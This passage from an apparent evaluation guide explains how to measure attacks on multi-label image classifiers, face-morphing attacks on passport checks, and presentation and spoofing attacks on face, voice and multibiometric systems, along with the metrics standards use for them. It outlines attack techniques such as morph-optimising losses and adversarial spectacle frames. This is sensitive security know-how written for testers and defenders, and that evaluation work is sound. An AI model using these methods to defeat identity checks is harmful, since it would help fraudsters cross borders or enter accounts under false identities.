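*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how success falls as the number of required labels rises, using attacks designed to make a classifier report as many labels as possible. The next table gives the share of images on which each of three attacks reached the required number, for the ML-LIW classifier and a set of photographs with 20 possible labels.

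| Labels the classifier must report | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | 29.3% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, 40 small steps | 98.0% | 94.9% | 85.8% | 29.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-CW, which also searches for a small change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66.2% | 44.8% |

An evaluator who tried only PGD would conclude that no attack can make this classifier report 17 labels, but ML-CW does so on two thirds of the images. The attacks did not share a perturbation budget, so part of the difference may come from larger changes. The drop in success rate along each row is more informative, and it can be abrupt. On a dataset with 80 labels, ML-CW made the same classifier report at least 65 labels on every image, but never all 80. On the 20-label photographs, PGD made a different classifier, ML-GCN, report all 20 labels every time.

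Spreading a small budget over every label can waste it. *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* gives an example in which an attack on 80 labels left 14 of them with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold for a "yes". Some labels are easier to change than others, and changing one can help or hinder changing another. When the paper's attack used this information to concentrate on a subset of the labels, it changed up to 131 percent more labels within the same budget. An evaluator whose attacker needs any three of many labels should likewise target groups of three that look easy to change together.

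An attack is harder when some labels must stay the same. If "vehicle" disappears while "car" remains, the contradiction can reveal the attack. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar counted an attack as successful only if every target label changed, then checked whether the remaining labels were still consistent with each other. On a set of web photographs, a simple attack on two labels changed both in 99.3 percent of cases but left consistent labels in only 31.7 percent.

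Requiring the attack to preserve all the other labels lowered the second figure to 18.5 percent. One reason is that some of those labels, such as "car" in the example, have to change along with the target. Another is that the step that changes the target labels often points in almost the opposite direction to the step that preserves the rest, so the two largely cancel. Mahmood and Elhamifar first add the related labels to the target set, then remove from each step the part that would affect the remaining labels. Their attack changed both target labels in 99.1 percent of cases and kept the labels consistent in 91.3 percent. An evaluator who tested only the simple attack would greatly overestimate how well consistency checks protect the system.

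Some attackers want to control a ranked list, such as the five labels that an image-search service displays. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) requires the $k$ highest-scoring labels to be the ones the attacker chose, in the order the attacker chose, and *QuadAttack* (2023) uses the same definition. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires the right set of labels but accepts any order. With five labels, the looser definition accepts 120 orders instead of one, so success rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

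Reza and colleagues also assume an attacker with less access, who sees the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients and must use many queries to estimate which changes would raise the probabilities of all the target labels. *MLA-CoE* (2026) gives the attacker only the final list of labels, so a change that brings a label close to the threshold looks the same as one that has no effect. Its evolutionary search succeeded more often, and with smaller changes, than the two best earlier methods for this setting. Evaluators who relied on those methods will have overestimated how well hiding the probabilities protects a system.

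## Testing one face image that must match two or more people

Two people who want to share a passport must both match a single image, whereas each burglar at the vault can wear a different disguise. They blend their portraits into a morph, which must resemble each of them closely enough for a face-recognition system to accept both. This is an all-of goal with two parts. Biometrics researchers have developed several ways to measure success, which can give opposite results for the same morph.

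### How two people come to share a passport

An accomplice with a clean record submits the morph with a passport application. The passport office issues a genuine document, and a fugitive takes it to an automated border gate, which compares live images of the traveller with the stored photograph. Unlike an evasion attack, which alters the live input, this attack alters the stored reference. It works only where applicants supply their own photographs. Ngan and Grother (2025) note that the threat falls considerably when the authorities can trust how the photograph was taken.

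In conference slides, Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2022) describe German activists who obtained an authentic passport in 2018 using a photo that blended the faces of one member and the EU politician Federica Mogherini. Slovenian police reported more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport within twelve months. By 2022, over 1,000 cases had been reported in total, according to the slides.

A morph can match two people because of how these systems compare faces. Many convert each image into a list of numbers, treat the list as a direction in space, and use the cosine of the angle between two directions as the similarity score. Two unrelated people have directions roughly at right angles, with a cosine near 0. An ideal morph has a direction halfway between them, 45 degrees from each, so its cosine with both is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. If a live photograph has a cosine of $g$ with its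 owner's typical direction, and its deviation from that direction is unrelated to the other person, its similarity to the ideal morph is $g/\sqrt2$. With $g = 0.7$ this is 0.49, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 accepts both people. The score is higher for lookalikes because their directions are closer together.

A morph need not blend the two faces equally. Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, point out that a morph weighted towards the accomplice is more likely to deceive the officer who takes the application and may still get the fugitive through the gate.

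### Counting a morph as a success

Scherhag and colleagues proposed the standard measure, the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). It is the share of morphs that match every contributor. For $M$ morphs, with $S_m^n$ the similarity between morph $m$ and a live photograph of contributor $n$, and $\tau$ the match threshold,

$$\text{MMPMR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\min_n S_m^n > \tau\Big].$$

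Using the minimum score makes this an all-of measure, because the morph succeeds only if every contributor matches. The live photographs must differ from the ones used to make the morph. Otherwise, the test leaves out the natural variation between photographs of the same person and overstates how well the morph works.

This formula uses one live photograph per person, but testers usually have several. Write $S_m^{n,i}$ for the score of photograph $i$ of contributor $n$, and $I$ for the number of photographs per person. Scherhag and colleagues offer two extensions. The best-attempt version, MinMax-MMPMR, requires at least one photograph of each person to match:

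$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\min_n \max_i S_m^{n,i} > \tau\Big].$$

The product-of-averages version, ProdAvg-MMPMR, takes the share of each person's photographs that match and multiplies the shares:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_n\Big(\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbb{1}\big[S_m^{n,i}>\tau\big]\Big).$$

Multiplying the match rates is safe because the formula does it separately for each morph. If half of all morphs match both people every time and the other half match nobody, the formula correctly gives 50 percent. Averaging over all morphs first would give a 50 percent match rate for each person, and multiplying those averages would incorrectly give 25 percent.

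*Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based Morphs?* (Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter measure, the fully mated morph presentation match rate (FMMPMR), which now has two definitions. The paper's printed formula pairs the first photograph of one person with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, then calculates the share of pairs in which both photographs match the morph. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) defines the FMMPMR as the share of morphs that match every photograph of every contributor.

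### One morph, several answers

Suppose a tester compares a morph with three live photographs of each person and gets these scores. The match threshold is 0.50.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplice | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Fugitive | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Two of the accomplice's photographs match and one of the fugitive's does. The measures give these results:

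| Measure | Result for this morph |
|---|---|
| MMPMR, using photograph 1 of each person | 0% |
| MMPMR, using photograph 2 of each person | 100% |
| MinMax-MMPMR (best attempt) | 100% |
| ProdAvg-MMPMR (2/3 × 1/3) | 22% |
| FMMPMR, Venkatesh and colleagues' formula | 33% |
| FMMPMR, Ferrara and colleagues' definition | 0% |

The 33 percent depends on the order the tester happened to number the photographs in. If the fugitive's second and third photographs are swapped, the face image no longer matches both people in any pair, and the result drops to zero. Averaged over all possible orders, the paired formula gives 22 percent, the same as the product of averages, so there is little reason to use the paired formula.

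The other measures answer different questions about the gate. If each traveller gets one try, the product of averages is the right one. If each gets as many tries as there are photographs, it is the best-attempt version. For a limit in between, let $a_n$ be the number of contributor $n$'s photographs that match. The chance that everyone gets through within $k$ tries, using randomly chosen photographs, is

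$$\prod_n\left[1-\binom{I-a_n}{k}\Big/\binom{I}{k}\right].$$

For the invented morph, this gives 22 percent with one try, 67 percent with two and 100 percent with three. Video frames from one visit to a gate share the same lighting and expression, so the tester should sample whole visits at random where the data allow.

Using the wrong measure matters more as the number of photographs grows. Suppose the image matches each photograph with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others. With one photograph of each person, it matches both people 4 percent of the time. With ten photographs of each, the best-attempt measure, which needs only one match per person, raises this to 80 percent. Requiring every photograph to match understates the attack's success. Even if each photograph matches 95 percent of the time, all 20 match only 36 percent of the time.

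Differences of this kind appear in published results. Venkatesh and colleagues made morphs of 140 people by several methods and tested them on a commercial system and on ArcFace, an open-source one. For morphs from StyleGAN, a neural network that generates faces, the commercial system's MMPMR was 64.68 percent and its FMMPMR was 41.49 percent. The figures on ArcFace were 39 and 21.1 percent. You also can't always tell from the label which measure a paper used. *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* (2024) calculates the product of averages but calls it "MMPMR" throughout its results. A buyer comparing two suppliers' figures needs to know the formula and the number of photographs per person.

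### Allowing for systems that reject genuine travellers

A system that rejects nearly everybody will also reject morphs. To allow for this, Scherhag and colleagues defined the relative morph match rate (RMMR), which compares the MMPMR with the rate at which the system accepts genuine users:

$$\text{RMMR} = 1 + \text{MMPMR} - (1-\text{FNMR}) = \text{MMPMR} + \text{FNMR}.$$

FNMR is the false non-match rate. When the measure equals 1, the system accepts morphs as often as genuine photographs. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) notes that the measure could in theory reach 2.

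Adding the two rates hides which one is high. In one of Scherhag and colleagues' examples, a system accepts 41 percent of morphs and rejects 1 percent of genuine users, for an RMMR of 42 percent. In another, the system accepts no morphs but rejects 55 percent of genuine users, for an RMMR of 55 percent. Someone who read the RMMR as a measure of vulnerability would wrongly rank the second system as more vulnerable.

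The formula also compares the rate at which two people are both accepted with the rate at which one person is accepted. Suppose a system accepts 70 percent of genuine comparisons and treats a morph exactly like a genuine photograph of each contributor. If each contributor makes one independent attempt, both are accepted 49 percent of the time. The RMMR is then 79 percent, so the system appears to resist morphs when it has no resistance. Reporting the MMPMR and the false non-match rate side by side avoids both problems.

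### Several attempts and several systems

People who share a passport may not know which company's system a gate uses, so a morph that deceives many systems is more useful to them. Ferrara and colleagues therefore proposed Morphing Attack Potential (MAP), a table in which the entry at row $r$ and column $c$, MAP[$r$, $c$], is the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least $r$ attempts on at least $c$ recognition systems.

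They calculated it for 5,748 morphs made from photographs of 150 people with seven morphing programs. Each of these people was also photographed live ten times at a simulated border gate. The four recognition systems were free software (ArcFace, Dlib, Facenet and VGG-Face), because results for commercial products might have exposed weaknesses in working gates. They set each system's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1 percent, following the guidelines of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The next table shows some of the results.

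| Photographs that must match, out of 10 | At least 1 system | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 29.3% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first row gives the attackers' success when each person has ten photographs and only one has to match, so it overstates what they could achieve at a gate that allows a single try.

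The low figures towards the right are due more to the recognition systems than to the morphs. Frontex's guidelines call for a false non-match rate below 5 percent, and none of the four systems met this on the study's genuine photographs. ArcFace came close at 6.0 percent, but Facenet rejected 27.5 percent of genuine comparisons, Dlib 29.8 percent and VGG-Face 31.4 percent. If attempts are independent, a system that rejects 30 percent of genuine comparisons has only about a 3 percent chance of accepting a traveller's own photograph in all ten attempts, so no morph could be expected to do well in the bottom row on such a system. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the high rejection rates lowered the apparent threat, and recommend choosing systems of similar accuracy that meet the guidelines.

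Comparisons within the table are more reliable, because every group of morphs faced the same four systems. Morphs with equal shares of both faces matched both people on at least one system in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.8 percent for morphs with a 30 percent share of one face. Printing and scanning made hardly any difference (39.1 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for digital images). The morphing program labelled C02 did better than C05 when a morph had to match both people on at least one system (51.6 percent, compared with 38.2 percent), but C05 did better when it had to match them on all four (1.9 percent, compared with 0.9 percent).

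*Deep Composite Face Image Attacks* (2022) reduces the table to a single number, G-MAP, by finding the lowest success rate on any of the systems for each kind of morph and averaging those rates. G-MAP can be higher than the share of morphs that deceive every system. If half the morphs deceive only the first of two systems and the other half deceive only the second, the lowest rate is 50 percent, but no morph deceives both.

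### A gap in the printed formula

Ferrara and colleagues' description of MAP suggests that the same systems must accept both people, but their formula only requires that at least $c$ systems accept the first person and at least $c$ systems, possibly different ones, accept the second.

Take two systems, X and Y, and a morph that matches the accomplice only on X and the fugitive only on Y. Each person has one accepting system, so the formula counts the morph as a success in MAP[1, 1]. There is no system on which both can use the passport. To require the same systems for both people, the condition should be

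$$\big|\{F:\ h_1(F)\ge r \ \text{ and }\ h_2(F)\ge r\}\big|\ \ge\ c,$$

where $h_1(F)$ and $h_2(F)$ are the numbers of photographs of the two people that match on system $F$.

The two conditions give the same figure in the last column, where every system must accept both people. In the other columns, the printed condition can give a higher figure but not a lower one. The difference is limited, because any two groups of three systems chosen from four share at least two systems. Every morph counted in the third column therefore has at least two systems that accept both people. If the published figures follow the printed formula, the share of morphs with at least one system that accepts both people is between 6.1 and 39.6 percent.

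Counting separately is sometimes right. The morph in the example could succeed if the accomplice only has to pass a check at the passport office, the fugitive only has to pass the gate, and the two places use different systems. But an evaluator testing for this attack should name the system each person must pass, since the morph would fail if the two systems were swapped.

### What the international standard adopted

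In August 2025, MAP became part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*. The standard covers images of faces, irises and fingers, and extends MAP to morphs of more than two people. It also states that such an evaluation "is not a security evaluation".

The standard's list of symbols still counts systems separately for each person. It defines a function that returns the number of systems accepting one person, and it selects morphs for which this number is at least $c$ "for both contributing subjects". The reference implementation is in an informative annex, which means it isn't binding. An evaluator can check how any MAP program counts systems by running it on the two-system case above. If MAP[1, 1] is 100 percent, the program counts systems separately for each person, and if it is zero, the program requires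 the same system to accept both.

The standard also defines three summaries of the table. A "robustness curve" combines the columns for each number of matching attempts, a "generality curve" combines the rows for each number of systems, and a weighted average covers the whole table. With equal weights, the first row of Ferrara and colleagues' table averages 16 percent, which is the average share of the four systems that a morph deceives, as the formula counts them. Because users choose the weights, two laboratories can report different averages from identical tables, so the full table is safer to rely on.

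The standard also defines a measure for morph detectors, which separately check images for signs of blending. It counts a detector's misses only among morphs that reach a chosen entry of the table, so catching morphs that would have failed anyway does not improve the detector's score.

### Results from recent systems and morphs

NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, was last updated in January 2026 with a new morph detector. It plots each recognition system's MMPMR against its false non-match rate, at a threshold where the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times stricter than the threshold Ferrara and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

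The plot shows that systems that miss fewer genuine matches can accept more morphs. In a presentation of the results, NIST (2022) highlighted one system that missed fewer than 1 percent of genuine matches and accepted 24 percent of morphs for both people. Another missed 2.4 percent of genuine matches and accepted 11 percent of morphs. Busch (2023), in *Face Image Morphing*, calls this the "morphing attack paradox" and explains that, at a fixed false match rate, a more accurate system tolerates more variation between photographs of one person, which also lets morphs through.

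The geometry described earlier suggests why. With a threshold of 0.4, a system that gives genuine photographs a typical similarity of 0.5 accepts them but rejects the ideal morph, which scores only $0.5/\sqrt2 = 0.35$. If a better system raises the genuine similarity to 0.7, the morph scores 0.49 and is accepted. Improving ordinary accuracy therefore won't necessarily solve the problem. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that five leading developers had greatly reduced their miss rates over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little or not at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

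Annalisa Franco, one of MAP's inventors, was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, her early results show that recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, but that the morphs are improving too. NIST's comparison is stronger evidence about the systems because it covers the same developers over several years.

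Attackers have certainly become better at serving both people at once. Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *Greedy-DiM*, generate a morph with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in a series of steps. At each step, their method adjusts the image to reduce a loss. If $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the distances between the morph and the two people, as a recognition system measures them, the loss is

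$$d_a+d_b+|d_a-d_b| = 2\max(d_a,d_b).$$

The last term on the left penalises unequal distances, so the loss depends only on the person who is harder to match, just as the MMPMR does. Suppose the system accepts distances below 0.6. A morph with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 fails and one with distances of 0.5 and 0.5 works, although both pairs have the same sum. The loss is 1.6 for the first morph and 1.0 for the second, so the search favours the second. Blasingame and Liu report an MMPMR of 100 percent on all three systems they tested. The search used only one of these, ArcFace, so the morphs also worked on two systems that the search had not used.

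Commercial systems can be just as vulnerable, even to simpler morphs. In their 2020 tests, Venkatesh and colleagues also made morphs with the older method of aligning the features of two faces and blending the images. These morphs had an MMPMR of 100 percent on the commercial system and 95.76 percent on ArcFace. Each figure is for a single system, so the closest comparison in Ferrara and colleagues' table is the 39.6 percent in the first column. Much of the gap may come from the recognition systems, because both systems that Venkatesh and colleagues tested accepted every genuine comparison.

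Printing and scanning a morph, as a paper application requires, offers little protection either. In *Printed and Scanned* (2026), the MMPMR for one set of morphs was 96.2 percent for the digital images and 97.2 percent after printing and scanning. The paper suggests that the process smooths away fine traces of blending while keeping the broader features that identify a person. The rise is only one percentage point, so it is weaker evidence that printing helps the attack than that printing doesn't hinder it.

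None of these figures accounts for the officer who looks at the application photograph. David Robertson presented a study at the 2026 workshop in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of equal-share morphs as matches for the fraudster, according to Biometric Update. If the attack must also fool the officer, an evaluator has to test the same morphs on both people and the gate and count those that pass both.

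### Matching several chosen people, or as many as possible

An image can also blend more than two faces. Ferrara and colleagues count such a morph as a success only if it matches every contributor, so a four-person morph that matches three of them is a failure. Scherhag and colleagues would count it as a success, because they recommend judging a morph by the two contributors with the best scores. They reason that a passport two people can use is already a threat. They also recommend reporting how many people matched as a measure of severity.

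The same geometry limits how many people one image can match. A direction equally close to $k$ unrelated people has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, or $g/\sqrt{k}$ once the variation between photographs is included. With $g = 0.7$ and a threshold of 0.4, the image can match three people but not four. This is a rough guide, because the directions for real people are not exactly at right angles to each other and an attacker still has to find an image that produces the required direction.

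Suppose the vault opens after its camera approves three employees. The camera checks one person at a time, each visitor first claims an identity, and nothing stops the same face from appearing three times. A burglar with one mask that matches three employees could then open the vault alone. If the system instead searches all employees and returns only the best match, the mask will probably produce the same name each time and supply just one of the three approvals. Similarity scores are therefore not enough, and an evaluator has to test the mask against the decision the installed system makes.

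Other attackers don't care whom they match. They look for a "master face", an image that matches as many enrolled people as possible, and its success is its coverage. With $N$ people enrolled and $S_e$ the similarity between the image and person $e$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[S_e>\tau].$$

Coverage is the share of people that a face image matches, while the MMPMR is a share of images. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, an ordinary stranger's face covers 0.1 percent of other people on average, so a master face with 20 percent coverage would match 200 times as many. For a set of images, the evaluator counts each person once. If two images cover 20 and 15 percent of people, and 10 percent of people are covered by both, the set covers 25 percent. An attacker who tries each image once would then have a 25 percent chance of getting into a randomly chosen account.

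A search for chosen targets and a search for coverage can select different images. Suppose the system accepts distances below 0.5. One image is at a distance of 0.55 from each of four people, and another is at 0.4 from three of them and 0.9 from the fourth. Minimising the largest distance, as Blasingame and Liu's loss does for two people, would select the first image, which matches nobody. A search for coverage would select the second, which matches 75 percent of the group.

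Coverage alone doesn't give the chance of opening the vault. If a master face covers 20 percent of the population and the bank's ten employees are independent random draws from that population, the face matches two of them on average and has a 32 percent chance of matching at least three. Real staff may resemble each other in age or background more than random people do, so their matches may cluster. The evaluator should count how many of the bank's own employees the image matches, and should estimate coverage for other banks only on people whose photographs weren't used to create the image.

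## Testing systems in which an attack must pass several checks

Many face and voice systems run several checks on each sample, and an impostor gets in only if the same sample passes all of them. For example, a burglar whose mask matches three employees still fails if the vault's camera detects that it is a mask. Passing every check is an all-of goal, but the burglar can't use a different disguise for each check, as they can for each employee. Evaluators often test the checks separately, which can make the whole system look much more or less secure than it is.

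### Error rates for each check and for the whole system

Suppliers often call presentation attack detection a liveness check. ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) defines error rates for this check and for the complete system. In the table, fakes "of one kind" are those made by the same method, such as silicone masks from one recipe.

| Rate | What it measures |
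|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of fakes of one kind that the liveness check takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the liveness check takes for fakes |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of fakes of one kind that the complete verification system accepts |
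| Impostor attack presentation identification rate (IAPIR) | Share of fakes of one kind for which a system that searches everyone enrolled returns the intended victim or, for some uses, anyone at all |

A bank that verifies claimed identities needs the IAPAR, because a mask counts as a success in that rate only if it passes every check. The evaluator should apply the same rule when recording which burglars can pass as which employees, counting a pair as a success only if a single presentation gets through the whole system.

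ISO keeps the kinds of fake separate because averages can hide a serious weakness. In its example, one system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, while another detects 85 percent of each kind. The first has the better average, 90 percent, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can evade detection every time. The standard therefore also defines rates for the most successful kind available to attackers of a given ability. Even these rates depend on the tester's skill, and another laboratory may get different results.

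The 2023 edition added a relative rate, which is the IAPAR plus the share of genuine users the system rejects. It has the same form as Scherhag and colleagues' relative morph match rate, and it also does not show which of the two parts is high.

Buyers should ask whether a published IAPAR includes a liveness check. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) uses an older name, impostor attack presentation match rate, for the share of fakes that match the victim, and reports the detector's errors separately. The matcher alone can greatly affect the rate. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews tests in which face-recognition systems, with a few exceptions, accepted over 90 percent of printed photographs and replayed videos. One exception also rejected many genuine users, which suggests that better matchers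 may be more vulnerable to fakes. In one set of results for 3D masks, systems accepted up to 28.2 percent of the masks when the false acceptance rate was set to 0.1 percent, but stopped them when it was set to 0.01 percent.

### Why the separate rates do not give the joint rate

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 masks of one kind. Ten pass the liveness check and 60 match the victim. By the limits on joint probability given earlier, the share that does both can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by 60 percent gives 6 percent, but this assumes that masks that pass the liveness check match as often as the others. The correct calculation is

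$$\text{IAPAR} = P(\text{passes liveness}) \times P(\text{matches} \mid \text{passes liveness}).$$

To measure the second factor, the laboratory has to run both checks on every mask and record the results together. It also needs many masks for a precise estimate. If six of the 100 pass both checks and the trials are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percent.

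Mixing different kinds of fake makes the separate rates even less informative. Suppose 50 of the 100 fakes are paper photographs, and the other 50 are silicone masks. None of the photographs pass the liveness check, and 20 percent of them match. Of the masks, 20 percent pass the liveness check, and all of them match. The combined rates are again 10 percent for liveness and 60 percent for matching, but a burglar who brings only silicone masks succeeds 20 percent of the time, twice the upper limit calculated from the combined rates.

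A disguise that helps an attacker pass one check can make another easier or harder to pass. A more realistic mask may look more like skin and preserve more of the victim's features, so the same masks tend to pass both checks. But covering more of the face gives an attacker more room to imitate the victim and may also make the disguise easier to detect. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, expect match and liveness scores to be dependent, because people make fakes to get high match scores. When they used match scores to help detect fake fingerprints, the detector's error rate fell from 18.36 to 13.86 percent.

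### Attacking a face detector and a matcher together

In a face recognition system, a detector has to find a face in the image before a second component can compare it with other faces. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) tested attacks on both components. They added large spectacle frames to photographs of five people. With full access to the system, they adjusted the frames' pattern to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, one for each component.

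The detector's first stage gave the unaltered faces an average probability of 0.78 to 0.93 of being a face. Frames with an unoptimised pattern lowered this to 0.47 to 0.55, and the detector no longer found the faces. With the optimised pattern, the average was 0.85 to 0.95. The disguise therefore hindered the attack on the detector until the attacker took the detector into account when optimising the pattern.

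The optimised frames fooled the matcher every time for all five people. Against the whole system, they succeeded every time for four people and 67 percent of the time for the fifth, an average of 93 percent. Attacks optimised against only one component always fooled that component but fooled both less than half the time. A tester who attacked only the matcher and reported that result would therefore overstate the attack's success against the whole system. Running the same images through the whole system would still miss the much stronger joint attack.

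Five people and one system are too few to estimate how often such attacks work elsewhere, and the results don't show whether printed frames would work in front of a camera. But the results are good evidence that an evaluator needs to optimise the attack against all the components together.

Someone who wants to avoid recognition has an easier goal. If the system raises no alarm when it finds no face, fooling either the detector or the matcher is enough. If a missing face does raise an alarm, the attacker needs the detector to find a face and the matcher to fail to recognise it. Singh and colleagues tested both cases, and their joint attacks succeeded every time for all five people.

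### A single cost for voice systems

Voice authentication commonly combines a spoofing check, which looks for synthetic or replayed speech, with a speaker check, which compares the voice with the claimed customer's. Researchers used to judge spoofing checks by their equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the check wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, argue that this is a poor measure for a check that never works alone. They use the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), the average cost of the combined system's errors:

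$$\begin{aligned}\text{t-DCF} ={}& C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,[m_c+(1-m_c)\,m_s]\\ &+ C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,(1-m_c)\,f_s\\ &+ C_{\text{spoof}}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,a_c\,a_s.\end{aligned}$$

The spoofing check rejects a share $m_c$ of genuine speech and accepts a share $a_c$ of fakes. The speaker check rejects a share $m_s$ of real customers, and accepts a share $f_s$ of ordinary impostors and a share $a_s$ of fakes. Each $\pi$ is the expected share of one group among all attempts, and each $C$ is the cost of an error. The three lines give the costs of rejecting customers, accepting ordinary impostors and accepting fakes.

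Suppose $m_c$ is 2 percent, $m_s$ and $f_s$ are each 1 percent, and the checks accept 10 and 60 percent of fakes, as in the mask example. Rejecting a customer costs 1, and accepting an impostor of either sort costs 10. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) uses shares of 94.05 percent customers, 0.95 percent ordinary impostors and 5 percent fakes. With these shares, the three lines come to 0.028, 0.001 and 0.030, for a total of 0.059. Accepting everyone would cost 0.595 and rejecting everyone 0.9405. Dividing the total by the smaller of these gives a normalised cost of 0.10, where 1 means that the system is no better than making the same decision for everyone.

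The product $a_c a_s$ assumes that the two checks make independent errors on fakes. If the joint acceptance rate can instead be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, the normalised cost can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.13. Kinnunen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the checks do different jobs and often come from different developers, who use different features and training data. They make it mainly for a practical reason, which is that separate teams can then measure their own parts. An unusually good recording could still fool both checks, and Kinnunen and colleagues recommend studying the dependence between the checks when both scores are available for the same recordings.

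The choice of measure can change which spoofing check looks best. *t-DCF* (2018), which introduced tandem cost as a measure, compared leading entries from two contests. The rankings by EER and by tandem cost differed when the assumed share of attacks was high, but at low shares the entries differed little.

Papers often report the minimum cost, calculated with the thresholds that work best on the test data, but a bank has to set its thresholds before it sees the attacks. When Kinnunen and colleagues set the spoofing threshold on separate development data, costs rose substantially in the scenario with the more varied attacks.

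In *a-DCF* (2024), Shim, Jung and colleagues proposed a successor that works for any system design. It takes the three error rates from the complete system's decisions, so it doesn't need to assume independence. According to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), a-DCF was the primary measure in one of the two main tracks of ASVspoof 5, a leading contest in the field.

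Some papers also report an EER for the whole system. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) explains that this measure groups ordinary impostors with fakes, so it depends on the mix of the two in the test. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports EERs of 0.16 percent for its spoofing check, 2.25 percent for its speaker check and 2.08 percent for the two in sequence. The combined figure is probably lower than the speaker check's because it includes many fakes that were easy to reject. The low EERs of the two checks did not predict how the system would perform on other data. Its a-DCF was 0.0375 on data from the collection used for training, but 0.32 and 0.40 on two other collections.

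Both cost functions also depend on how common the tester expects attacks to be. Halving the expected share of fakes lowers the cost but doesn't change an attacker's chance of getting in. A bank should therefore ask for the whole system's acceptance rate for each kind of fake as well as the average cost.

### Whether faking one trait is enough

One fake can be enough to fool a system that checks both face and fingerprint, depending on how the system combines the match scores. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the system accepts a total of at least 1.0. A burglar whose fake fingerprint scores 0.85 and whose own face scores 0.25 gets in with a total of 1.10. If the system instead required each score to reach 0.5, the burglar's face would fail.

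Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, compared ten ways of combining the scores. They set each system's threshold to reject 2 percent of genuine users, then tested it with real fakes of one trait and the impostor's own version of the other. The table shows average acceptance rates for six of the methods.

| How the system combines the scores | No fakes | Fake fingerprint only | Fake face only |
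|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum (both must reach the same threshold) | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio that allows for fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated strong fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

One fake was often enough to get an impostor accepted under every method, although none accepted more than 4 percent of impostors who used no fakes. The minimum rule was the weakest against fake fingerprints, even though it accepts someone only if both scores reach the threshold. The impostors' own faces must therefore have reached the threshold in at least 53.5 percent of those attempts, so the shared threshold was evidently too low for faces. A separate threshold for each trait might fix this, and an evaluator should test that before ruling out a requirement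 that both traits match.

Small differences in the table mean little because the results for fake fingerprints varied between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 points. The test also paired faces and fingerprints from different people, which is common practice, so it can't measure whether someone who fakes one trait well is also likely to fake the other well.

Earlier studies often assumed that a fake scores as well as the real trait. Biggio and colleagues found that real fakes usually score somewhere between ordinary impostors and genuine users. They model a fake's score as

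$$S^{F}=\alpha S^{G}+(1-\alpha)S^{I},$$

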